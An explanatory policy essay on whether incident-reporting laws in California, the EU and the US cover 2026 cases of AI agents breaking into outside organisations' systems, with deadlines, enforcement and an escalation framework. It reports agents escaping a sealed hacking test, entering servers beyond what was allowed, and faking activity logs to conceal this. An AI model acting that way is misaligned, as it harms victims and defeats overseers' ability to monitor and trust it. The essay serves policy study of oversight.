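California and the European Union give developers of the most powerful AI models reporting duties similar to those of a treadmill company, which must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission when it learns that its treadmills may be dangerously defective. It is doubtful whether those laws covered the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had received subpoenas, requests for information and public criticism over the break-ins, but apparently no fines.

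### Duties to report and promises to behave

In July 2025, only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents in essentially the same way. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office.

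*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the American deadlines. The Next Web gives the deadlines in the EU's code of practice in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

| Rule | Binding? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
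| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, and enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | No, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act | 5 days for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for other serious harm |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | No | None comparable |

Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires American companies to report such break-ins. The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits.

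In October a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The White House's demand for disclosure was therefore not clearly legally binding.

A promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could bring a case against a developer that publicly promises audits and skips them. But the FTC would have to show that the promise misled consumers, which is much harder than showing that a report arrived late.

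### Whether a developer must report a break-in that injures nobody

The following hypothetical case is close to what happened at Hugging Face. A developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills in a sealed environment. An agent escapes, breaks into another company's servers and copies private files. The victim spends $2 million on repairs, and nobody gets hurt.

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

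1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or their theft or alteration, leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true, such as an event that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

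The first and third require an injury, and $2 million is only 0.2% of the damage that the second requires, so only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied it to the Hugging Face break-in. They thought the agents had arguably used deception, and that the test was not designed to provoke it. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to meet, because the break-in was far removed from mass injury or destruction.

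When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide. On 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later, METR published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The faked logs strengthen the case that there was deception, but they don't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had grown.

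Under the state laws, a developer may also need to investigate an incident thoroughly to know whether it must be reported, even though the report is meant to start that investigation.

The AI Act's definition is broader but vaguer. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no monetary threshold for serious property damage. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers that attack reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

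| Rule | Must the developer report the invented break-in? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Probably, within 5 days, if the Act covers the model |
| US federal guidance | It counts as a "control incident", but reporting is voluntary |

The federal guidance is the clearest because it defines a control incident by what the agent did. An incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

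A duty to report would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role within days of discovering it, and the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The narrow definitions matter more when a company doesn't disclose an incident voluntarily.

In September 2026, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had not filed an incident report with the AI Office. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

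Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident in May, when thousands of its agents are said to have taken over a German website. A Commission spokesman said on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that the company had not reported it. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to check whether a developer complies if officials and journalists cannot agree on whether a report exists.

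### The dispute over models never placed on the market

The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it had never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The AI Act also exempts research activities. Some lawyers say this puts testing out of the regulator's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

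One possible reply is that OpenAI had already released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, and so had duties concerning it, though lawyers could dispute whether those duties cover an internal test with some safeguards switched off. Another is that the Commission could rely on the separate duty to assess and reduce risks. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

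The exemption is sensible while a model stays in a laboratory, because researchers need freedom to study dangerous abilities and the model threatens few people outside. This reasoning no longer holds once an agent gets out. Arnold and Llerena also note that the models developers use internally will often be their most capable ones, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. A rule that applies only from release can therefore leave out the riskiest period.

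California goes slightly further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that a law requiring companies to share their risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

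### Investigations in Brussels and the United States

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information or access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", much as the FAA prefers agreed fixes.

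For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. In the deterrence model, the European fine could justify expensive safeguards even if the chance of receiving it were small, but California's would hardly affect the decision to adopt them.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office after their models broke into outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. Several news outlets called these requests an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was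 assessing the answers.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

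Consumer protection law is poorly suited to these incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was a third party rather than a customer OpenAI had misled. To win a case, the FTC would probably need to connect the incidents to something unfair or deceptive in how the companies treated consumers, such as claims about the safety of their products.

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. An order to preserve documents is useful because the state AI laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep after an incident, as LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

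Prosecutors would find it harder to bring criminal charges, because the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to access Hugging Face's servers, and the agents themselves cannot be prosecuted.

This pattern of enforcement could discourage openness, because a developer might conclude that silence is safer. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures and then received subpoenas and formal requests. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

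Regulators have taken some steps to reduce this risk. The FTC also made demands of companies other than the two that disclosed most. In Europe, reporting a serious incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The research group GovAI goes further in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. It would combine this protection with independent investigations and compulsory plans to fix the fault, so that the failure itself is not tolerated.

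### Late notice in Australia and Philadelphia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government about a month after discovering the breach, by emailing a general public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. By November the magazine Information Age was reporting that Australia planned an AI crackdown.

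In a smaller incident in July, Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police said the delay of about two months was unacceptable. The tip was arguably a near miss, since detectives could have wasted time on it or suspected an innocent person.

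The two delays had different causes:

| | Incident | Developer discovers it | Authority learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June | About a month before telling the government | September |
| Philadelphia tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Had a 72-hour deadline applied, Australia would have heard several weeks earlier, but Philadelphia's police only a few days earlier, because these deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident. Faster notice in a case like Philadelphia's requires better monitoring, which costs money. A strict deadline could give developers a reason to look for incidents less carefully, unless the law also punishes late discovery.

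A report under SB 53 goes to California's emergency services office, so it may not reach the victim. A developer could meet the reporting deadline without telling the organisation whose computers its agent had entered.

### Grok's two failures

Governments responded very differently to the two best-known failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot. After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of its posts, though the complaint was mainly about insults to President Erdoğan. Poland's digital minister said he would report xAI to the European Commission, which arranged to meet representatives of X, the social network where Grok posts. Within a week of the posts praising Hitler, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

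Around the new year of 2026, users began asking Grok to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images. At the peak it produced roughly 6,700 an hour, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). This was partly misuse by users, but xAI had released an image editor that complied with their requests.

This time authorities moved within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January and then demanded that xAI stop producing the images. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. xAI limited image editing on X to paying users, and then said it would block edits that put real people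 in revealing clothing.

The law probably explains much of the difference. Many countries already banned sexual images made without consent, and almost all banned sexual images of children. Ofcom and the Commission could immediately use their existing powers over online platforms. Few countries had a law that clearly covered a chatbot's antisemitic remarks. The image edits also had thousands of identifiable victims.

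Grok is weaker evidence that tolerating one failure causes the next. The two failures involved different functions, and xAI acted against each fault within days. But correcting Grok's text in July did not ensure that xAI would release its image editor with adequate safeguards. If a regulator only asks a company to fix the latest fault, the company can comply each time without improving how it tests new features.

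### A proposal for deciding when an incident is serious enough

Gomez and colleagues argue that current laws would miss harms like Grok's images because those laws treat each incident separately. A single edited image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but millions of them together would rate 4 or 5. SB 53 has no provision for combining them.

Their proposal, which assesses the law as it stood in April 2026, puts each incident through eight criteria:

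1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the rules' scope, as military uses might be?
3. Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing the harm require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
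8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems share?

A yes to the third question triggers escalation at once, even if nobody has suffered harm. Otherwise, escalation generally requires severe harm that crosses borders. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means they can set the incident aside.

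Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | A state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Claude; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the planting of propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
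| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a future school shooter |

The break-in from the earlier example would probably meet the third criterion for escalation, because the developer had lost control of its agent. But the case of the agent that pursued the programmer led only to an alert, so escalation depends heavily on what assessors count as losing control.

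The tests are useful for finding gaps, but they cannot show how accurate the criteria are, because the same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Under measurable definitions, neither Grok's images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, yet both escalated after the researchers assessed their combined severity. That result may be sensible, but it depended more on the researchers' judgement than on the scale.

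Psychological harm raises another difficulty because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If these signs always triggered escalation, escalation would be constant. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. An increase from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean more than 200,000 extra people a week, although no single conversation would stand out.

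This method could itself normalise harm, because it treats the present rate as acceptable. It would also miss a slow rise if regulators compared each model only with the one before, so they would need to measure every model against the same baseline.

### Whether early rules would set the wrong standard

Sceptics of regulation can argue that nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, so an early law may entrench bad practice. The state reporting laws support this argument. California adopted a definition in 2025 that, by its own official's account, did not cover the most prominent incident of 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. The voluntary standard for infant sleepers is an even worse example, since it approved the 30-degree angle of a product in which babies had died.

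However, the state definition covered too little, whereas sceptics usually fear a rule that is too strict. A mistaken reporting rule is also less dangerous than a mistaken design rule, because it creates some unnecessary paperwork or misses some incidents but doesn't force engineers to build an unsafe product.

Delay is also risky because, without a clear rule, developers decide for themselves what to report, and their habits may become the standard that later laws copy. OpenAI appears to have read the European reporting duty narrowly when it reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the RubyGems incident. It has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The third view would predict this request if OpenAI expects outsiders to demand disclosure anyway and wants its rivals to face the same demands.

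A broad reporting rule could overwhelm regulators with minor reports, as consumer complaints did at NHTSA. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report a few urgent events immediately and combine the rest into periodic reports. A developer with five break-ins and 2,000 minor bypasses in a year would then send five urgent notices and four quarterly summaries instead of 2,005 separate reports.

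Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to adjust what developers must report as knowledge improves. This is a good way to avoid locking in the wrong standard, but it also lets an agency weaken the duty. NHTSA used similar freedom to relax its crash-reporting order in 2025. Legislators could set a minimum in law, such as a duty to report any break-in to an outsider's computers, that the agency could add to but not reduce.
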